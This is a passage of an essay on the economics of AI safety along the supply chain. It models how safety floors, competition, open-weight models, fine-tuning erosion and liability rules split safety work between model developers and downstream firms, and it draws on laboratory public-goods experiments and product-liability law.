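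Counting that harm usually strengthens the case for safety, but not always. Safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so firms sell more of the service. If most of the harm comes from accidents that training cannot prevent, the extra sales can add more harm than the training removes.

More competition does not always raise the target either. Each additional firm leaves the others with fewer customers, so each has less to lose from accidents and aims lower. Safety rises with the number of firms only once the developer does all the safety work, because its data then serve more buyers. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, find a similar conflict in a game with one developer and two competing firms. Policies that strengthen price competition reduce the firms' margins and their incentive to fine-tune, which can lower quality, whereas policies that strengthen quality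 competition always leave consumers better off. Their game does not include safety, but a firm with thin margins would have the same difficulty paying for it.

### Floors on the firms and on the developer

Tsoy proves a result for each kind of floor, assuming perfect enforcement.

A floor on the finished product changes nothing if it is at or below k_m, the downstream firms' own target. If it is above k_m, the firms top up safety to the floor instead, and the developer invests at least as much as before. With a floor on the developer, the developer collects the larger of the required amount and what it would have chosen anyway. The firms still top up safety to k_m, so total safety never falls.

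To compare the two, suppose the model is worth 400 to each of the 100 firms before accidents and data costs:

| Rule | Developer's data points | Each firm adds | Effective safety | Developer's profit | Each firm's gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a product floor up to 100 | 625 | 75 | 100 | 10,625 | 112.5 |
| Developer floor of 6,400 | 6,400 | 20 | 100 | 7,600 | 140 |
| Developer floor of 14,400 | 14,400 | 0 | 120 | 1,433 | 158 |
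| Product floor of 120 | 625 | 95 | 120 | 10,458 | 111 |
| Product floor of 120 and developer floor of 2,500 | 2,500 | 70 | 120 | 9,833 | 123 |

A product floor of 99, just below existing practice, has no effect here, but it would backfire in Laufer and colleagues' game. The product floor is also the cheaper way to make these products safer, because the developer's data lose so much value in the transfer. Reaching 120 costs 14,400 with a developer floor, 10,125 with a product floor and 9,500 with both, the lowest possible cost. I added the last row because Tsoy considers the two kinds of floor only separately.

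The firms and the developer would again lobby for different laws. The firms gain from any floor on the developer that the developer can afford to meet, while the developer would much prefer a floor on the product.

Strict rules can still drive the developer out. In this example, it leaves if its own floor exceeds about 16,000 data points, so a developer floor can raise safety to about 127 at most. A product floor can go up to about 387. Above that, the firms gain too little from the model to pay a fee that covers the developer's costs. If the model were worth 300 to each firm instead of 400, the developer would already leave at a developer floor of 14,400 data points.

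A subsidy avoids this risk, but it has to go to whoever decides the final level. If the government pays half of the firms' data costs, their target rises from 100 to 141. If it pays half of the developer's costs instead, the developer collects 2,500 data points, and the product's level stays at 100.

All of this concerns ordinary errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are alike and that none can use AI to drive its rivals out of business.

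### Why the two models disagree

According to Tsoy, the backfiring effect arises because Laufer and colleagues use quadratic costs and don't model downstream competition and bargaining directly. I think this is right about bargaining, half right about costs and wrong about competition. In Tsoy's game, competition determines how high the firms' target is, but a firm with no close rivals would still have a target and make up any shortfall.

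Neither paper makes the following argument. For a given model, a safety floor on the product can raise the amount of safety a downstream firm chooses but not lower it. So the product can become less safe only if the developer contributes less and the downstream firm is one that would not fully make up the difference if no law applied. A firm that tops up safety to a fixed target would make up the difference, as long as the developer was contributing less than the target to begin with.

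How much of a developer's cut reaches the customer depends on two rates. Let c be the rate at which the downstream firm's cost of one more unit of safety rises as it does more, and v the rate at which the value of one more unit to that firm falls as the product gets safer. For small cuts, the share that the firm leaves unrepaired is

c / (c + v)

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the market pays the same for every unit of safety, so v is zero and the whole cut reaches the customer. In Tsoy's game, every data point costs the same, so c is zero and the firm makes up the whole cut. Quadratic costs therefore matter, but they pass the whole cut on to the customer only when the market also pays a constant price for safety.

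Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the two firms in the running example still have quadratic costs and split revenue evenly, but revenue is now (10/3)·β1 − 2·β1², so each increase in safety adds less revenue than the last. The downstream firm then makes up half of any cut in the developer's contribution. Without a rule, the developer contributes 0.17 and the downstream firm adds 0.33, so the product again reaches 0.5. Floors between about 0.46 and 0.5 backfire, and the largest loss of safety is 8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the original game.

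The way the developer gets paid in Tsoy's game provides a separate protection. The developer and a firm settle the fee after the developer has invested, and they divide what is left once the firm has paid for its own safety work, so a developer that leaves more work to the firms gets a lower fee. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the developer's share of revenue doesn't shrink when its partner has to spend more on safety.

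This is enough to prevent backfiring even with quadratic costs and a constant price. Suppose the firms in the original running example agree on a flat fee after the developer invests, and the fee gives the developer half of the revenue left after the downstream firm's safety costs. Without a rule, the developer contributes 0.25, the downstream firm adds 0.5, and the developer earns 0.1875. With a product floor of 0.7, just below the unregulated 0.75, a developer that contributed nothing would earn less. Its partner would spend 0.49 to earn 0.7, and the developer's half of the remaining 0.21 would be only 0.105. Under any floor that the firms already meet, the developer gains nothing by changing its contribution, because the old outcome is still available and the floor can only reduce what the firms divide in other outcomes. Bargaining over revenue shares before anyone invests, as in the earlier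 simulations, doesn't have this effect.

The payment rule matters most when the developer already exceeds the downstream firm's target. Suppose each unit of safety costs the downstream firm 0.6 and earns it 0.5, so its target is zero and it voluntarily adds nothing. A developer with half the revenue and the usual costs contributes 0.25. Under a product floor of 0.2, the developer cuts its contribution to about 0.03 and the downstream firm has to supply the rest, so safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2. Tsoy's developer with 1,000 customers also exceeds their target of 100, by 36. It doesn't cut its contribution because it would lose more in fees than it would save on data.

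The danger for a regulator is therefore greatest when downstream firms would not replace missing safety work on their own and the developer's income does not depend on what that work costs them. The regulator can learn little about either condition from the number of competitors.

### Other developers and open-weight models

A downstream firm that can choose among several developers can threaten to switch. Tsoy argues in an appendix that this threat lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, if switching is costly enough for developers to earn something. The threat works the same way when the alternative is a free open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

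But lower fees also leave the developer less able to afford to meet a floor. Suppose the 100 firms in the example could instead use a free model that is as safe as the developer's was before safety training. The developer's profit drops from 10,625 to 625, and a floor of 2,500 data points reduces it to zero. Any stricter floor drives the developer out of the market. The firms then take the free model and do all the safety work themselves, so safety stays at 100 even with a floor of 14,400, which would have raised it to 120 if there were no free model.

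With 1,000 firms, a floor can make the products less safe. If the developer's floor is above roughly 83,000 data points, the developer leaves the market, the firms switch to the free open-weight model, and safety falls to 100, below the 136 the developer would provide without a rule. A very strict rule backfires in this way only if the law does not hold the open-weight model to the same floor. Tsoy does not combine floors with open weights, so these figures come from my own extension of the model.

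Openness rules can also affect how much downstream firms adapt a model by changing the fee the developer charges. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that expects a competitor to enter later. The developer may charge a low fee at first so that the downstream firm gains experience with its model and stays. If the law requires full openness, switching becomes so easy that the developer stops trying to keep the firm and raises its fee immediately. The firm may then adapt the model less, even though openness has made adaptation cheaper.

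*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines laws that exempt open-source models from some duties. In its game, the developer sometimes does best by opening the model exactly as far as the exemption requires, which is minimal compliance applied to openness. Both papers find that a rule for developers changes how much work the downstream firm does, but neither measures safety.

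Competition looks worse in models of rivalry between developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more developers shifts them from safety to speed. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, show that a new company with far less data can outperform an established one if it faces weaker safety pressure, because the established company has to give up some performance for safety. A rule that binds only the largest developers could therefore send customers to less careful ones.

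*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares rules for a hypothetical race between three developers to build AI that surpasses human experts. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on the share used for capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent and lengthens the race to 69 months. The safety requirement reduces the risk less because each developer still gains as much from going faster. Gan also finds that developers would slow down voluntarily if they all published their findings immediately, since none could then get ahead, though real open releases are late and incomplete.

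*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two developers choosing how fast to advance. In this model, faster progress in safety research makes restraint more likely but never rules out a race. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that rivalry can also delay releases that would have benefited both firms. If a rival's release reveals whether a technology is safe, a developer may free-ride on the rival's risk-taking, waiting to learn from its experience instead of releasing its own product.

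In Tsoy's model, competition tends to raise safety among downstream firms because an accident hurts the firm that caused it and helps its rivals. In the racing models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, safety work slows a developer down, and a catastrophe hurts every developer, no matter which one causes it.

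## Evidence on whether firms rely on each other and whether gaps can be filled

No published study appears to have measured a developer changing its safety work because a law bound its downstream firms, or the reverse. Such a study would need figures for both firms' safety work from before and after a rule that covered only one of them, and companies rarely publish these. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from technical tests of models before and after adaptation, and from laboratory games in which people contribute to a shared good.

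### How firms have responded so far

The closest available measure of how people respond to an AI law is how often they mention it. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for references to the EU AI Act. Of more than 4.2 million cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Four fifths of the cards that mentioned it contained a statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners assigned responsibility to whoever builds on their model, and others to the developer of the model they had started from.

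An owner who writes that users must comply with the Act may have done a lot of safety work or none, so the count can't show whether anyone is free-riding. The lack of such statements on the other cards is also hard to interpret. The search ended in September 2026, only a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and many owners may believe that an exemption for open-source models covers them. According to one discussion thread, the owner of two older image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, did change course and retired them partly in anticipation of the Act, but this was a developer responding to a rule on developers.

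Research on how rules change engineering work has the same limit. *From Regulation to Engineering* (2026), for example, concerns privacy law and the people who must follow it, and reports a strong association between the law and software developers' privacy practices. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) cites a case study of three German organisations that wrote policies in response to regulatory pressure, but whose staff then bypassed those policies to keep up the pace of work. In the game, every firm that stays in the market meets its floor. But if a partner's staff bypass its policy, a developer that leaves work to that partner may be relying on work that nobody does.

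Public documents on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, look much as one would expect if firms relied on each other. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, nearly all of which ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model, and in all four cases the same company had built both. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally offered safeguards as optional modules.

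Secrecy would look the same, though. The index covers what companies publish, and a company may test its product thoroughly without saying so.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) provides somewhat better evidence of behavior, from a survey of 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build applications on them. The application builders complained of incomplete documentation and made up for it by testing models themselves, comparing several sources and checking what other users reported. No law required them to do this, and it resembles the top-up behavior in Tsoy's model more than the fixed addition in Laufer's.

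Only about 5 per cent of the invited application builders responded, so those who did are probably more careful than most. Even among them, fewer than a third traced a model's origins beyond its immediate parent. They were also filling a gap in information, and someone still has to repair any flaw that testing reveals in the base model.

### Three ways for safety work to combine

Whether the downstream firm can make up for missing work depends on how the two firms' contributions combine. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguished three cases and illustrated them with the defence of a city:

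- **Total effort:** the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

In Varian's model, each unit of effort costs the same and adds less reliability than the last. Under both total effort and best shot, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride. Under weakest link, a party that does less than its partner lowers the result for both, and the partner cannot make up the difference. Each therefore matches the other up to the level that the less motivated party wants.

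Laufer and colleagues assume total effort, one of Varian's three cases. A safety floor has different effects in the other two. The table below applies all three to the running example. Varian does not analyse safety floors, so the figures combine his cases with the costs and revenue of the safety-only game.

| How the work combines | Product safety without a rule | With a product floor at 80 per cent of that level | With a developer floor of 0.3 |
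|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Weakest link | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best shot | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Under weakest link, the developer cannot leave its safety work to the downstream firm. If it hands over a model with safety 0.1, the product stays at 0.1 whatever the downstream firm does. With a product floor of 0.2, that product could not be sold and the developer would earn nothing. A product floor therefore binds both firms, so a floor of 0.4 makes each contribute 0.4. A floor on the developer alone does not make the product safer, because the downstream firm still contributes only 0.25. This is the reverse of the result under total effort.

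Under best shot with an even revenue split, the developer contributes nothing even without a rule, so a weak product floor cannot make it do less. If the developer takes 70 per cent of the revenue, it would do all the safety work itself without a rule and bring the product to a safety of 0.35. A product floor between about 0.18 and 0.3 would then lead it to stop and leave all the work to its partner, making the product less safe.

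Real products mix these cases. For the software that summarises clinical notes, two reviews that catch different errors are close to the total-effort case, and two filters that catch the same errors are close to the best-shot case. A flaw that only the developer can find and a hazard that only a visit to the ward would reveal fit the weakest-link case, because either one can injure a patient however well the other firm did its part.

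### What a downstream firm can add

A downstream firm can put safeguards around a model without changing it. Staufer and colleagues found that, of the 30 agents in the index, eight have makers that limit what the agent's tools may do, seven have defences against hostile instructions hidden in the material they read, and nine can run in an isolated environment. HubSpot, a business software company, confines its customers' agents mainly to internal databases and company tools, which limits the damage from mistakes.

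Some of this work is necessary even when the base model is good. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. The agent's instructions, tools and surroundings therefore have to be safe as well. This makes agents partly a weakest-link case, and a stricter minimum standard for the model would not make up for careless work on the rest.

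Downstream firms can also filter what goes into a model and what comes out. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, notes that a lack of common standards makes such tools slower and more expensive to deploy. It also describes fear for a firm's reputation as a common motive for safety work where the rules are still unsettled. In the game, the lack of standards raises the downstream firm's cost of safety, c1, and the fear for reputation is part of the price of safety, r. These sources establish that filters and monitoring are available, but they don't measure how much harm either prevents, so how large a gap a downstream firm could fill this way remains an open question.

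Further training can also make a model safer, though training it for a profession does not do so automatically. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall gain in safety from medical training across several model families. One family, UltraMedical, became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. A medical company can evidently improve on the base model's safety, but it has to set out to do so.

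### What adaptation can erode

The losses in those three families contradict the assumption that a downstream firm can add safety but never remove it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, shows the same problem. A general model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 5.60 for safety, while a version with further medical training scored 4.50, about a fifth less. The loss was greater for a model four times the size. The best commercial models scored above 9.

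This can happen even when the training material is harmless. *DataShield* (2026) traces the loss to a general increase in compliance. After such training, a model can still detect that a request is harmful, but it is more likely to go along with it. Downstream firms often want a model that follows instructions better, so this is a case, in the terms of the full game, where work on performance interferes with safety.

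Suppose adaptation destroys a fifth of the developer's safety contribution, and nothing else in the running example changes. The developer now gains less from each unit of safety, so it contributes 0.20 instead of 0.25. Of that, 0.16 survives, and the product's safety reaches 0.41. Product floors between 0.33 and 0.41 backfire, but the largest loss is about 20 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without erosion, because the developer has less surviving safety to withdraw. Erosion also makes regulating the developer less effective. A developer floor of 0.4 brings the product's safety to 0.57, compared with 0.65 without erosion.

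A downstream firm can limit the damage in several ways. *DataShield* proposes screening training material beforehand for examples that would reduce safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that ordinary training material on mathematics, sentiment and programming made two models less safe. To limit this, it adapts methods for teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a patch for models that have already lost safety. The paper tests the patch on variants of two small open models and does not claim perfect recovery.

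The developer can also influence how much of a model's safety survives further training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers altered three models before training them further, and the altered models then scored between 32 and 88 per cent lower for harmfulness than the unaltered ones. A downstream firm that can reach a model only through the developer's service cannot make such a change itself. In this case the developer's work limits the damage that the downstream firm would otherwise do, so an equal amount of downstream work is not a substitute for it.

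The downstream firm has to notice a loss before it can repair it. In the game, the firm knows exactly how safe the model is on arrival. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that in practice the firm may know only part of how the developer built the model and may weaken safeguards without realising it. The developer can't check every adaptation either. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 in 2023. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that firms in the chain often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when several firms' work is combined.

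The developer's test results are of limited help in judging an adapted model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a reliable estimate of such a model's safety requires several rounds of training and testing under different settings. Following this recommendation would raise the cost of downstream safety work, especially for small firms.

These measurements show the direction of the effect better than its size. They come mostly from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the scores mainly reflect how a model handles harmful requests. A hospital that buys a summariser worries more that it will leave out a patient's allergies, which these scores don't measure. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of downstream modifications causing real-world harm, perhaps because injuries are hard to trace to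 one change in a model.

### Whether first movers exploit those who follow

Even if a downstream firm can fill a gap, the developer may not be willing to leave one. In theory, it will do so whenever it benefits. Varian showed in 1994 that people who contribute to a shared good in turn may give less in total than people who contribute at the same time, because the first contributor can give nothing and rely on the next.

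Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2010. In the experiment, 192 students at the University of Nottingham played in pairs. Each had 17 tokens to keep or put into a shared account that paid both players, with each further token adding less than the last. One player in each pair, here called the keen player, earned more from the account than the other. In some sessions both chose at once, and in others the second player saw the first one's choice. Everyone played 15 rounds with randomly changing partners and was paid in cash for one round, £12.69 on average.

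In the main version, the keen player would want 15 tokens in the account if they were the only contributor, and the other player would want six. A self-interested second player tops the account up to their own target. A downstream firm does the same under a product floor, except that its target comes from a law rather than from its own payoffs.

| Who chooses first | Predicted total | Actual average total |
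|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 15 | 14.3 |
| The less keen player | 15 | 13.3 |
| The keen player | 6 | 10.2 |

When the keen player went first, the total was 4.1 tokens lower than when both players chose at once. Theory predicted a drop of nine. Only 7 per cent of games ended exactly as theory predicts, with nothing from the first player and six tokens from the second.

Going first did not raise the keen player's earnings either. In theory, the keen player should have earned 1,340 points by going first and 1,150 when both players chose at once. In practice, the keen player averaged 1,203 points by going first and 1,289 when both chose at once. Many second players were willing to lose money to punish a first player who gave little. When the less keen player went first, the second player gave less than the amount that would have maximised their own earnings in 49 per cent of games. Most punishment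 followed a first contribution of two tokens or fewer, and punishment became more common as players gained experience.

Gächter and colleagues also ran a version in which the keen player had so much more to gain that theory predicts they would provide everything even when going first. The second players free-rode almost exactly as predicted, and the keen player earned 1,164 points, close to the predicted 1,150. First players who gave a lot rarely received anything extra in return. The laboratory evidence therefore supports free-riding by the firm that moves last, as in Tsoy's model, more strongly than free-riding by the firm that moves first, as in Laufer's.

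In an earlier experiment by Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, the two players stood to gain almost the same amount. By the end, players behaved much the same whether they chose in turn or at the same time. Fairness may have had more influence there because equal contributions led to nearly equal earnings, which made a fair division easy to find.

A safety floor would weaken the restraint these students felt. A student could punish a selfish partner by giving a little less, but a downstream firm can't let its product fall below the legal floor. Its only comparable punishment is to drop the product and lose its own revenue as well. The students also saw exactly what their partner had given, while a downstream firm often can't tell how much safety work the developer skipped.

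On the other hand, the students could not choose their partners or make agreements with them, whereas firms can switch developers, refuse to renew a deal or negotiate safety terms. The experiment probably understates free-riding by a dominant developer whose customers can't inspect its model, and probably overstates it between two firms that expect to work together for years.

### What happens when a minimum is compulsory

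Other experiments test whether people who must contribute a minimum reduce their voluntary contributions. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put 108 students into groups of three for 20 rounds, with new partners every four rounds. In each round, students simultaneously chose how many tokens to contribute to a shared good, up to a maximum of seven. If everyone followed their own interest, each would contribute three.

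For some groups, Andreoni made the first two of those tokens compulsory. In theory, students would give three anyway, so the minimum should leave total giving unchanged and reduce voluntary giving by exactly two tokens.

| | No minimum | Two tokens compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Average total contribution per student | 2.78 | 3.35 |
| Of which voluntary | 2.78 | 1.35 |
| Share of contributions of four tokens or more | 25.6% | 38.9% |

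Voluntary giving fell by 1.43 tokens, which offset 71.5 per cent of the two compulsory tokens. In the last round with each set of partners, when nobody had a reason to maintain good relations, the offset rose to 84 per cent. Most of these students saw only their voluntary choices, with the compulsory tokens already built into the payoffs. Another 18 saw the requirement stated as an explicit minimum, and their average contribution was also 3.35.

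A minimum set below the self-interested contribution thus raised the total by about a fifth. Part of the increase is mechanical, because 16 per cent of contributions without the minimum were zero or one token, and raising those to two would by itself add about 0.25 of the extra 0.57 tokens. The rest came from people who gave more than they had to. Andreoni suggests that generous people worry less about exploitation when they know that everyone else must give something.

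This result does not refute the backfiring effect, because the minimum applied equally to everyone and nobody moved first. Weak floors also do no harm in Laufer's game when they are set at the same fraction of existing practice for both firms. The experiment is more informative about layered rules of that kind, and it suggests that they might even help slightly where theory predicts no change.

Later experiments found less of this benefit. Chan, Godby and colleagues (1998), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, used two levels of compulsory contribution and changed the groups every round. They could not reject a complete offset in two of their three comparisons, but did reject it in the one most like Andreoni's. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found that students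 offset an imposed contribution almost completely.

Outside the laboratory, the offset looks much smaller. Andreoni cites studies of charities in which government grants displaced private donations at rates between 5 and 28 per cent, with about 13 per cent for public radio. These field studies measured donors, not regulated firms. Donors may give out of sympathy or because giving feels good, and they may not know how much the government has paid. A developer that knows its customers' legal duties when it plans its safety budget has fewer such reasons to keep contributing, so the laboratory rates are probably the better guide to what it would do. Inspection records from an industry where the law binds both supplier and seller, such as food, would be a closer comparison than either the laboratory or the charity studies.

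## Liability and contracts between developers and downstream firms

A safety floor applies before a product goes on sale, and it gives a firm that meets it no legal reason to do more. Under liability, a firm pays afterwards for the harm its product causes, so it always has a reason to reduce that harm further. But the developer and the downstream firm both made the product, and each considers only the share of the damages it expects to pay.

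### How sharing damages weakens both incentives

In the running example, the firms have equal costs and split revenue evenly. Suppose the product also causes outsiders harm worth 2 − β1, so each unit of safety prevents harm worth 1. Suppose too that the firms earn enough from the product's performance to stay in the market in every case. If we include the harm to outsiders, the best safety level is 2, with each firm contributing 1.

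If the developer pays a fraction s of the damages and each unit of safety prevents harm worth h, the contributions are

- Developer: (δr + s·h) / 2c0
- Downstream firm: ((1 − δ)r + (1 − s)·h) / 2c1

| Who pays for the harm | Developer contributes | Downstream firm adds | Safety of the product | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Each pays half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
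| Developer pays all | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Downstream firm pays all | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Each pays the full amount | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Best for everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Liability doubles the product's safety, but the firms split the damages just as they split the revenue, so no split gives both firms the full incentive to improve safety. Making each firm pay for all the harm, one to the victims and the other to the state, would remove the weakening caused by splitting damages. Safety would still reach only 1.5, because the firms also split the revenue.

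How damages are split matters more when the firms' safety costs differ. If safety work costs the downstream firm half as much as it costs the developer (c1 = 1/2), safety reaches 1.75 when the downstream firm pays all the damages and 1.25 when the developer does.

Neither formula contains the other firm's contribution, so a developer cannot make its partner do more safety work by doing less itself. This result assumes that each unit of safety prevents the same amount of harm. If the first precautions prevent the most harm, a downstream firm facing damages will do less when the developer has done more, as in Tsoy's model.

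Under a negligence rule, a firm pays damages only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Suppose the courts expect each firm to contribute 0.9. If the developer has done so, a downstream firm that falls short pays for all the remaining harm, not half. The best it can do while falling short is to contribute 0.75 and pay 0.35 in damages, which leaves it about 0.18 worse off than if it had contributed 0.9. Both firms therefore meet the standard, and safety reaches 1.8.

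Neither firm takes more care than the courts' standard requires, because a firm that meets it pays no damages. This is minimal compliance again, and outsiders bear the remaining 0.2 of harm. A standard of 0.2 for each firm would change nothing. If the standard were above about 0.97, the downstream firm would rather fall short and pay damages.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole sum from either firm, which can then try to recover the other's share. If both can pay, the result is the same as an ordinary split. If the downstream firm has no money, it ignores the damages and adds only 0.25. A developer that owes only its own half then contributes 0.5, so safety is 0.75 and victims recover half their losses. A developer that owes everything contributes 0.75, so safety returns to 1 and victims recover in full. But the richer firm then does most of the safety work, even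 if the poorer one could do it for less money.

### Should the developer or the user pay?

So far, this section has combined the two firms' work into a single total. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) separates the two tasks. A developer chooses how reliable to make its AI, and a human expert chooses whether to check the AI's recommendations. The Toulouse School of Economics hosts this version, dated March 2026. An earlier version with the same title and abstract is a University of Barcelona working paper (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025).

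An expert, such as a surgeon, chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one worth V. With probability q, the risky option causes a third party harm H, which exceeds V. If it does, the expert also suffers a loss d, which no court can shift to anyone else. De Chiara and colleagues call d the reputational concern, though it includes the expert's sympathy for the victim.

1. The developer can pay to raise the AI's reliability above a publicly known baseline, and it sets a price. The expert cannot see how much it invested.
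2. The expert decides whether to buy the AI's recommendation. With a probability equal to its reliability, the AI is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss.
3. The expert can pay k to check the answer, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.
4. The expert chooses an option, and any harm occurs.

If the expert is liable, they bear all the harm and therefore check exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer then invests nothing in reliability, because buyers will not pay for reliability they cannot see. If the developer is liable instead, it does invest, but the expert often checks too little and takes too many risks.

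The table shows the model's solution for De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative values: V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. Joint profit is what the developer and the expert earn together after paying damages, so it also measures overall welfare in the model.

| Baseline reliability | Who is liable | Final reliability | Does the expert check? | Chance of harm | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
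| 0.5 | Expert | 0.50 | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | Developer | 0.63 | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | Expert | 0.80 | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | Developer | 0.89 | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 0.9 | Expert | 0.90 | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 0.9 | Developer | 0.98 | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

With these values, developer liability becomes the better rule at a baseline of about 0.65. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that, for high-risk activities (those too dangerous to undertake without further information), expert liability can be better only where it leads the expert to check, and developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

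The rule that yields the higher joint profit is not always the safer one. At a baseline of 0.8, harm is almost three times as likely under developer liability, but joint profit is higher because the expert saves the cost of checking and acts on some lucky guesses that a check would have rejected. A regulator that cared only about preventing harm would keep the expert liable until the baseline reached about 0.89, where a liable expert stops checking.

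Reputation can replace some of the missing legal incentive. In the table, d is too small to matter much, so the expert follows every favorable recommendation without checking it when the developer pays for the harm. If d were above about 13.3 (V/q), the expert might check even when the developer is liable.

However, a developer that expects checks has less to gain from reliability. With the values above, one more percentage point of reliability saves a liable developer 0.03 in expected damages if nobody checks, but only 0.006 if the expert checks. Better human checking can therefore make the AI less reliable. Experts who care more about their reputations may also reject the AI unless it is very reliable, and a developer that cannot prove its AI is that reliable may then stop investing.

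De Chiara and colleagues consider two compromises. The first is to make the developer liable only if the expert checked, but experts would then check too often to escape liability, and courts would need proof that they had checked. The second is to split the damages between the developer and the expert. This gives each side part of the incentive, but the more the expert pays, the less the developer invests. Neither compromise would be necessary if buyers could observe the AI's reliability, because they would pay for a better AI, and making the expert liable would lead both sides to the best choices.

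### How the law treats suppliers of components

Product-liability law has long dealt with goods that several firms make together. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a reference work on American case law, describes two ways a component supplier becomes liable for harm from the finished product. The supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and that integration caused the defect and the harm.

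Suppliers of raw materials have more protection. Under the Restatement's commentary, a basic material such as sand or gravel cannot have a defective design. Its supplier may be liable if the material is contaminated, but the manufacturer is responsible if it chooses the wrong material.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the component rules to AI. A mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, and argued that Google had supplied a component. The court held that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character.AI used similar technology that Google had made public. But the mother also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design, and that the product could not have existed without Google's computing services.

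The judge let the claim proceed without making findings of fact, because the court had to accept those allegations as true at that stage. Google denied making the app "or any component part of it", according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. The order also cites a case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker did not by itself amount to substantial participation in integrating them.

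*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the rules for components and raw materials and proposes that courts weigh five factors:

- the relative expertise of the firms
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which a firm deploys the system
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use and its risks
- how far each firm contributed to the harmful outcome

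Suppose the clinical summariser leaves out a patient's allergies. If it does so because the medical company trained it on notes from a ward that records allergies elsewhere, most of the factors favour holding that company responsible. If it does so because the base model drops details from any long document, most of them favour holding the developer responsible, since it could have fixed the flaw once for every customer.

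The rule that ties a developer's liability to its participation in integration could discourage developers from giving help that might make products safer. A developer that helps a hospital supplier integrate its model is more likely to be liable than one that sells access and asks no questions. Giving weight to what the developer should have foreseen would reduce the incentive to stay uninvolved.

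The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, so a victim need not prove fault. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* notes that a firm's responsibility depends on its place in the value chain. According to the blog KI Codex, Article 8(1)(b) covers the maker of a defective component integrated under the control of the finished product's manufacturer.

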